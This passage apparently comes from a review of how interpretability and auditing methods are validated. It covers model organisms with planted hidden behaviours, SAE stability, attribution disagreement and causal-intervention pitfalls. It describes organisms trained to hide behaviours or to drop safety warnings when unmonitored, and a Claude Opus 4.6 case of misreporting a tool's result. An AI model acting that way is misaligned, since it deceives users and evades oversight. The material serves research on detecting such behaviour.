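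The best results also came from comparing an organism with the model it was made from. The methods generally did worse without that original model, and an auditor of a frontier model often doesn't have one. The models in this study were small and the quirks trivial, so the exact rates may not carry over to deception in large models. But since training method alone can change a detection rate this much, a score from organisms made in only one way is weak evidence about organisms made in other ways.

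### Organisms that training has damaged

Training can also degrade an organism's general behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested organisms from AuditBench and two other collections. Most kept their general knowledge but followed instructions less well and became less consistent in their preferences. Some leaked their training data. The synthetic documents in AuditBench describe a fictional model called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of 18,584 completions by the AuditBench organisms built on Qwen 3 14B mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those presented the hidden behaviour as documented fact.

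Leaks make an audit unrealistically easy. In a reply to the post, another group described a tool it had built to find them, which ranks a model's completions by how much more likely they are under the organism than under a reference model. An auditor using this tool and no interpretability method detected 73% of the behaviours in AuditBench, compared with 58.0% for the best tool in the original study.

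Other replies disputed the diagnosis. An AuditBench author pointed out that the Qwen versions had been a side project, trained without written reasoning and in an altered chat format, and that the main results came from Llama. These training choices probably explain why the Qwen models' reasoning broke down, but it is less clear that they explain the leaks. Another commenter noted that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well.

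Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, turned these concerns into criteria. A valid organism should:

- show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent;
- keep the original model's knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation;
- write reasoning that a judge can't tell apart from the original model's;
- have no obvious trace of its training in activations on unrelated text, as measured by the method of Minder and colleagues.

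By their count, none of 11 earlier studies of model organisms had reported on all of these points. When Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the Pando models, the models had kept 85.7% of the original model's conversation quality and 46.7% of the naturalness of its reasoning. Retraining them on the same rules with DPO largely restored both. When the tools were run again, the logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Across 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens also revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

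Damage can therefore make a behaviour harder to find, while leaks and traces make it easier. In a third set of models, which Wang and colleagues trained to make biased medical decisions, racial bias was more visible in those with better medical knowledge, but gender bias was less visible in those that were better at conversation. All of these are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that a model's condition causes the difference.

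They recommend DPO over imitation, and a final step that blends the trained weights with the original ones:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

In one model that treated younger patients more aggressively, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to count as planted, though medical accuracy kept improving. The researchers advise against mixing in chat data, which made the reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Minder and colleagues instead recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour. The two recommendations address different faults, and even before mixing, the medical models had almost no activation traces to remove.

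Reinforcement learning may do less harm to the coherence of a model's preferences than other stages of training. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) ran Arcadia Alignment's tests on a model organism at every stage. Training on documents and transcripts made its preferences less coherent, reinforcement learning did little further damage, and the total drop in coherence was much smaller than in earlier organisms.

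### Checking that the behaviour is there

A miss counts against a method only if the model has the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set two criteria in advance for the AuditBench models they wanted to use in their experiments. The model had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the original model's rate also had to be above 20 percentage points.

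Only 7 of 13 models passed. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, hide messages in synthetic data or write reward functions with loopholes. If those behaviours were absent, a method that described all 13 models correctly would report only seven behaviours, and a benchmark that counted the other six as misses would give it a score of 54%.

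That is an extreme reading, since a model can have a behaviour and still fall short of the criteria. It may show the behaviour on only 40% of prompts, or the original model may already do the same thing often, as is plausible for flattery. The test also used the Qwen versions, which were trained on transcripts and then with KTO. Sheshadri and colleagues had tested the Llama versions and found that each showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama, but they didn't require a minimum difference. The result is a good reason to report the strength of each behaviour next to the detection rate, though it doesn't overturn AuditBench's main findings.

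No single rate is enough to show that a model has a complicated behaviour. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes models meant to behave well only because they infer that their developers are watching. It uses about eight metrics to decide whether a model is really reasoning this way, so establishing the "known" answer itself required interpretation.

Kane and colleagues also trained five organisms of their own, each with a matching control. One organism stops warning users about dangers when its instructions say that nobody reviews its answers. Its control was trained on the same requests but learned to give the warning every time. A tool that reacts only to narrow training should react to both models, so a difference between its results on the two is better evidence that it has detected the behaviour. Their own method briefly trains a small share of a model's weights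 on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, and models that already have the behaviour pick it up faster. The method distinguished all five organisms from their controls, but it requires the auditor to guess the behaviour first.

### When failure on an easy case is informative

Zhong and colleagues defend their artificial rules by arguing that failure on an easy case is still informative. If a method can't find a simple rule over ten labelled fields, it is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, where nobody has listed the candidates. On this view, the real task is at least as hard as finding planted behaviours, and making those behaviours more realistic would only worsen the results.

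The argument assumes that planted behaviours are easier for the method under test to find than natural ones. That is plausible for methods that exploit the traces of narrow training, and a method that misses a behaviour with these traces has little chance of finding one without them. But the Lottery includes planted quirks that an activation oracle almost never reveals, and nobody knows whether natural behaviours are harder to find than these. Some of the AuditBench models were also trained to hide their behaviours. An unwanted behaviour that a model picked up by accident may lack this protection, so it could be easier to find. Damage to a model can also hide a behaviour, at least from the logit lens.

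Pando provides direct evidence that its test was fair. Attribution methods identified which fields mattered from the same network and the same ten inputs, so the tools that failed to report this missed information that was available. The conclusion is weaker for two of the tools. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries predate the planted rules and may have had no latents for them, and the logit lens was applied to damaged models. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on an off-the-shelf SAE to find something a model learned after the SAE was trained, as auditors often do, but weaker evidence against an SAE trained on the finished model.

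When every method fails on a planted behaviour, the failure is much harder to interpret, because the methods may all be inadequate or the activations they read may not contain the behaviour. A probe trained with labels can help distinguish these explanations. If it can detect the planted behaviour from the same activations, the other methods missed information that was present.

Successes also need careful interpretation, because a method that finds a behaviour only in models trained on synthetic documents may be detecting effects of the documents rather than the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on model organisms made in many ways, including by distillation, and matching the strength of the behaviour across them. Sheshadri and colleagues advise auditors to validate tools on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future frontier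 model with a problem that arose without being planted. Tests on unplanted behaviour avoid this uncertainty, but they lack the known answer that makes a positive control useful.

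## Agreement between methods and between runs

When researchers study a behaviour that nobody planted, they have no known answer to check an explanation against. They often see whether another run or another method produces the same explanation, and trust it more if so. This agreement is weaker evidence if both results could be wrong for the same reason.

Agreement can mean three things:

- **One method, rerun with another random seed.** The seed sets the random starting weights of an SAE or a probe. Agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on that accident, but both runs have the same data, training objective and assumptions.
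- **Similar methods on one model.** Two attribution methods may both start from the gradient, for example. Agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the details in which they differ.
- **Methods that rest on different assumptions.** A language model that describes activations and a map of causal connections have fewer weaknesses in common, although the same researchers usually apply both to the same model and the same text.

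### How much a second check adds

Suppose a sound claim passes each of two checks 90% of the time and an unsound one passes each 30% of the time. Passing one check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises confidence in a claim from 50% to 75%. If the checks err independently, a sound claim passes both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and an unsound one 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the ratio is 9 and confidence rises to 90%. If the checks share all their errors, any claim that passes one also passes the other, so the ratio stays at 3 and confidence stays at 75%, no matter how many such checks a researcher adds.

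Most real cases lie in between. If unsound claims that pass one check also pass the other 60% of the time instead of 30%, the second check contributes a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The combined factor is 4.5, which raises confidence to 82%.

Disagreement is also useful evidence when the errors are independent. Exactly one of the two checks passes for 18% of sound claims and 42% of unsound ones, so a split result lowers confidence in a claim from 50% to 30%.

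Researchers can use negative controls to estimate how much two methods' errors overlap. Suppose each method reports a certain finding in 30% of networks with random weights. If their errors were independent, both would report it in about 9% of these networks. If both report it in nearly 30%, the second method adds almost no protection against this kind of false discovery.

### Few latents recur between seeds

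Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires a way to pair their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which matches the latents one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The similarities formed two clusters, one high and one low, which makes the choice of threshold less arbitrary.

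By this rule the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With seven more seeds on the small model, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for the older ReLU design than for TopK.

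Latents that recurred in more runs had higher automated interpretability scores on average, but many without a match also scored well. One, described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Someone using that SAE who found no latent for court citations could easily and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent them.

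SAEs can also appear to agree because they started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between Gemma Scope SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that all Gemma Scope SAEs had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depend on it. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that an SAE can score well while most of its directions have hardly moved from where they started.

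### The same scores from different latents

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and sparse probing came close to the reference on much less data, while other scores went up and down without a clear trend. Matching the latents by Paulo and Belrose's rule gave a different picture, shown here for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

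| Activations used in training | Latents with the same partner in both matchings | Latents that also reach a similarity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Similar scores therefore don't guarantee that two dictionaries contain the same latents. If both matchings pair the same two latents, that is weak evidence that the latents share a meaning. In one moderately similar pair from a ReLU SAE, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

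The shortage of data may explain only part of the mismatch, since Paulo and Belrose found just 30% to 42% overlap between SAEs trained on the same data. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). This would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different seeds might match even less.

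The paper includes a proof that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents as the data grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. Non-identifiability means the second assumption is false, and more data doesn't change that.

### Stable errors and unstable truths

Changing the seed changes only where training starts, so if the objective favours a wrong dictionary, every run will tend to move towards it. For example, feature absorption, which leaves gaps in a general latent, lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed. The probes that predicted Alice's opinion instead of a review's sentiment also agreed from run to run. Runs are about as likely to agree when they share an error of this kind as when they are correct, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

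An unstable latent, on the other hand, may belong to one of several valid ways to divide up the same information. Suppose three latents in one dictionary point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and three in another dictionary point along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The directions in each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same space, so any activation in that space can be written as a combination of the directions in either set. But no latent in one set has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with any latent in the other, so by the 0.7 rule the two dictionaries have no latents in common.

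Something like this seems to happen in real SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared runs across several models, layers and designs. Unstable latents did not recur individually, but they were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs. Most of them responded to rare patterns in spelling or wording. Each had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and the stable latents accounted for most of the effect on both.

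If an unstable latent lies in a region that recurs across runs, a researcher can still make a claim about that region. The recurrence doesn't show that the network uses the region, because the training text or the SAE's objective could also produce it in every run. Someone who monitors a model with a single latent may lose that latent when they retrain the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds to build more stable dictionaries, without losing explained variance.

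### The disagreement problem in attribution

The best-known study of agreement between attribution methods is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), from a time when researchers mostly applied these methods to classifiers. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign, because the methods' scores are on different scales.

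Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose one method explains a loan decision by debt (+), income (−) and age (+), in order of importance, and another by debt (+), age (−) and income (−).

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-three lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those with the same rank in both | 1/3 |
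| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign in both | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

They applied the measures to six methods. Four use the gradient: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. The other two are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect over all possible orders of adding the features. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods had a signed rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

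The methods that agreed often computed their scores in similar ways. On records of criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients both multiply by the input, so their agreement is weak evidence that either describes the network.

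Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. If the output is the smaller of x and 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, but integrated gradients starting from x = 0 gives a score of 1. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change at x = 2 and integrated gradients measures the total change in output between x = 0 and x = 2.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours plausible explanations even when they are wrong. The paper also reports that 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule or no way at all to resolve conflicts at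 work, but this figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer and two used a measure of faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree on them. This might make the models easier to explain, but once training has rewarded agreement, a user can't count that agreement as an independent check.

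### When every method gives the same uninformative score

Even when attribution scores agree, they may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that have two popular properties, completeness and linearity. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a blank image. It is *linear* if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

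The theorem shows that any behaviour of a network near an input, as one feature varies, is compatible with any score for that feature. For each such pair, some network has exactly that behaviour, and every complete and linear method gives the feature exactly that score. The theorem requires only that the possible networks include simple piecewise linear functions and that the baseline extend beyond the neighbourhood of the input.

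An example with one feature shows why. If the input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0, completeness fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0). One network computes f(x) = x. Another computes 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both networks. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises the first network's output and lowers the second's.

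A positive attribution score doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. If SHAP and integrated gradients both give a loan applicant's income a positive score, the applicant still can't infer that earning more would improve their chance of approval.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to chance. For questions like these, the researchers recommend changing the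 feature many times and recording the output, which is simpler and gives a direct answer.

### Thousands of perfect circuits

Circuits should be easier to identify, because researchers test them by removing or changing parts of the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

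They first ran every possible circuit in this network with everything else removed, and 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate values. They required that changing the units always have the same effect as changing the values. They found 159 ways to match values to units that met this requirement, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches are incompatible, since they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

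As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

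With so many perfect candidates, two search programs may return the same circuit only because both select for small size. That criterion is reasonable, but it still left more than one explanation in these experiments. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the researchers also reported how many other circuits passed the same test.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation isn't always necessary, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know what the network computes internally, for instance whether it checks for signs of being tested. Large language models differ a lot from these toy networks and may have fewer rival explanations, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why.

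### A cross-check on Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It could have been deceiving the user or mixing up the two answers.

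Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the transcript with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and referred back to that answer instead of the tool's. They then used circuit tracing to produce an attribution graph, which maps influences. The graph showed a feature for "ends in 91" active on the original question and a feature for "ends in 92" active on the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, but the "ends in 91" feature had more influence.

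The methods support different parts of this account:

| Claim | Features and attribution graph | Language model that describes activations | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had computed 491 before the tool replied | "Ends in 91" active on the question | Descriptions suggest an answer computed in advance | None reported |
| The earlier answer led to the output | It outweighs the tool's result | Suggested, but a description of an activation can't trace causes | None reported |
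| Afterwards, the model represented its report as false | Deception features active after the answer | Descriptions mention deception at that point | When the model wrote the user's next turn, it produced "are you sure?" |

The two methods complement each other well on the claim that the model computed 491 early. An NLA's verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might read the problem from an activation and do the arithmetic itself. A feature in the graph is a much simpler function of the activations and is less likely to add an answer that isn't in them. The graph could be wrong in other ways, for example if "ends in 91" is a poor label for the feature.

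The evidence for the causal claim comes mainly from the graph. The conclusion that the model didn't plan to deceive is even weaker, because it depends partly on finding no signs of deception before the answer, and descriptions can omit information that the activations contain.

The history of the case also makes the two methods less independent than they look. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that the team first saw features for bugs and deception, which led it to ask whether the model meant to deceive. The graph then suggested the harmless mechanism, and an activation oracle supported the claim that the model associated its answer with deception. That oracle wrote free-form descriptions instead of answering questions, and may have been an early version of the NLA. Three months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented the NLA as the source of the hypothesis and the graph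 as the test.

Both accounts could be accurate if the team went back and forth between the tools. In that case, the people reading the NLA's descriptions may already have known what the graph showed. Descriptions contain many claims, some of them false, and a reader with a hypothesis in mind can pick out the ones that fit. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a second group had read the descriptions without knowing about the graph and reached the same conclusion.

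More general comparisons have a similar weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE latents, even though many specific claims in the descriptions were false. Latents usually stand for broad concepts, so agreement with them can support a description's theme without testing its details.

Another case from the same audit had better support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The oracle's descriptions and an SAE latent both indicated that the model was representing Russian well before the message contained any obvious clue. The team suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Those examples are evidence from outside the network, so an error in reading activations could not have produced them.

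## Testing an explanation by intervention and prediction

Evidence from outside the network, like the faulty training examples in the Russian case, rarely turns up, but researchers can produce new evidence by changing something inside the network. If an explanation is right, changing the part it names should change the behaviour in a particular way, which researchers can write down before running the experiment. An effect predicted in advance can fail to appear, whereas someone who tries 40 interventions and then looks for one that fits the explanation will probably find one.

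A useful prediction names the output that should change, the direction and rough size of the change, and some outputs that should stay the same. "Latent 300 matters for sentiment" rules out almost no results. A more useful prediction is that switching off latent 300 will weaken the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" and leave its arithmetic unchanged. This prediction is wrong if the preference doesn't weaken or the arithmetic changes.

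### Three interventions and their controls

| Intervention | What the researcher does | How the result can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies an activation, or part of one, from another run | The two inputs differ in more than the property of interest | Use inputs that differ only in that property, and check that patching between inputs that share it changes nothing |
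| Ablation | Removes a component or direction, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average | Any damage of that size would hurt the output | Remove a random component or direction of equal size |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations | Any push of that strength would disturb the model | Add a random direction of the same length at the same layer and tokens |

Two ablations that each delete one direction may not be equal in size, because activations vary more along some directions than others. The comparison is fairest when both ablations remove the same amount of variation. Comparing ablations can change the conclusion, as it did for BERT, where deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the directions for parts of speech.

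Interventions on SAE latents need another control because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) first passed activations through the SAE without editing any latent. They measured every effect against that run to avoid mistaking reconstruction error for the effect of a latent.

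### A direction that works for the wrong reason

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even though the explanation is false. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction instead of a whole activation. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

new activation = old activation + (p′ − p) × v,

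where p is the old activation's component along v and p′ is the component in the other run.

Suppose the activation is (c, 0), where c is 1 or −1, and the output is its second number. The output is always 0, so it doesn't depend on c. A researcher patches along v = (1, 1)/√2, from a run with c = −1 into a run with c = 1. The component along v is p′ = −1/√2 in the source run and p = 1/√2 in the run being patched, so the change is −√2 × v = (−1, −1). The new activation is (0, −1), and the output moves from 0 to −1. The researcher could easily conclude that the network represents c along v and uses it to produce the output.

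The direction v combines two others. The first, (1, 0), varies with c but is *disconnected*, because no later step uses it. The second, (0, 1), affects the output but is *dormant*, because it is 0 on every real input. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one. Two other patches reveal the problem because they leave the output at 0. One replaces the whole activation, giving (−1, 0), and the other replaces only the second number.

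A random-direction control would not reliably catch this in a large network. Researchers often find v by *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect. A direction chosen this way will usually produce that effect more strongly than random ones, whether or not the network normally uses it.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, which processes each token separately, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

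The experimenters used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix that produces 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later. The experimenters could therefore remove the disconnected part of the MLP direction exactly. For the residual stream, they removed the part that three of the name-copying heads don't read.

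| Patched part | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

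The lead is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names. The residual stream direction passed both checks, since its effect remained when the experimenters removed the disconnected part and when they patched everything. In the first check, most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared, and in the second, the model became slightly more confident in its original answer.

The search also found a direction with an even stronger effect after the experimenters replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. This test applies the random-weight comparison to a causal method and shows that DAS can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

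Makelov and colleagues also patched single facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along directions in the MLPs often changed the answer, but the effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They connect this to a puzzle about fact editing, in which a small change to an MLP's weights can replace a fact even in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Such an edit can work through a dormant pathway, so its success is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

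### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects reflect how networks spread information over many units, and that a good method should find them.

Wu and colleagues' main counterexample is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The second number is always 0, so the third carries the signal. They removed the disconnected part of the third number's direction and calculated that only 20% of the patch's effect remained, so the test would reject a genuine direction.

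That figure depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than 1. They add that rescaling it to length 1 would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling removes the discrepancy, because patching from x = 5 into x = 1 then gives an output of 5, the full effect. The toy network doesn't support the test either, because the supposedly illusory direction gives the same result. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels are artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden numbers makes the two directions swap roles.

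The objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the lead without changing behaviour, for example by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that accounts for half the lead matters even if it can't switch the answer alone. The right name's average lead of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing that lead by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1.

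The facts experiment did switch answers, but it trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues note, such a direction may only insert the other answer. So neither experiment shows an illusory direction that switches most answers on new examples. But they do show that a patch can work through a part of the network that contributes little in normal runs. A researcher who wants to know where a computation happens needs to rule that out.

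### Real causes that seem to do nothing

The opposite error occurs when a researcher removes a real cause and the behaviour hardly changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely token. Both effects occurred in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

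Suppose a layer adds 10 to the right answer's score, which causes a later layer to subtract 4. Removing the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 6. If the removal also causes a backup component to add 5, the score falls by only 1, and the researcher may well conclude that the layer is unimportant. Holding all later layers at their values from the original run would show the full drop of 10. But this combination of activations would never arise naturally, so the test measures the layer's direct contribution rather than what would happen without it.

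Some of this counteraction happens even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart did not. The pattern appeared only later in training. When the researchers changed how much one layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest this helps explain why steering often requires pushing a feature far beyond its normal strength.

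Redundancy can have the same effect without any compensation. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small's activations for the same kind of sentence and found latents that each responded to one name. Ablating one reduced the right name's lead by 0.7, from an average of about 3.7. With 15 such latents ablated together, the model still chose the right name in 98% of sentences. The 15 latents accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so much of the information about names may have been elsewhere.

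That experiment refutes the claim that the model needs these latents, but not the claim that it uses them. If several components are redundant, a researcher has to remove all of them to see an effect. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If removing a single component has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component plays no part.

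### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit is a more ambitious explanation because it names every component that supposedly does the work. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this claim into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
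- **Independence.** Once a researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what is left should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the experimenters added at random.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were compiled programs, for which the right answer is known, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

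| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculating a proportion (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits are from GPT-2 Small, and the other discovered circuits are from smaller models. The experimenters could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit and 20% of those in the name circuit with little loss. Even so, both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour more closely than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

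Passing any of the three tests requires cautious interpretation, because a circuit passes when the data fail to show a fault, and a small sample makes that more likely. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that scores 10 points too high on half the inputs and 10 too low on the rest would pass.

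The method of removal also affected the results. For the name and later-year circuits, the experimenters replaced activations with ones from an altered sentence, such as one with "1901" in place of "1973". Removing the circuit this way did more damage than removing the entire model, which should not happen if damage measures importance. This may be because partial removal mixes activations from two sentences. The anomaly disappeared when the experimenters set the activations to zero instead. Someone who reports damage from only one kind of removal may therefore be measuring an effect of the replacement.

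### When the mapping does the work

Researchers can also test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For the name task, the algorithm might first determine whether the repeated name came first, then choose the other name. Researchers need an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values and back. They take an intermediate value from another input, insert it into both the algorithm and the network, and compare the outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps that produce matching outputs. Wu and colleagues treat higher accuracy as a reason for more confidence in the algorithm.

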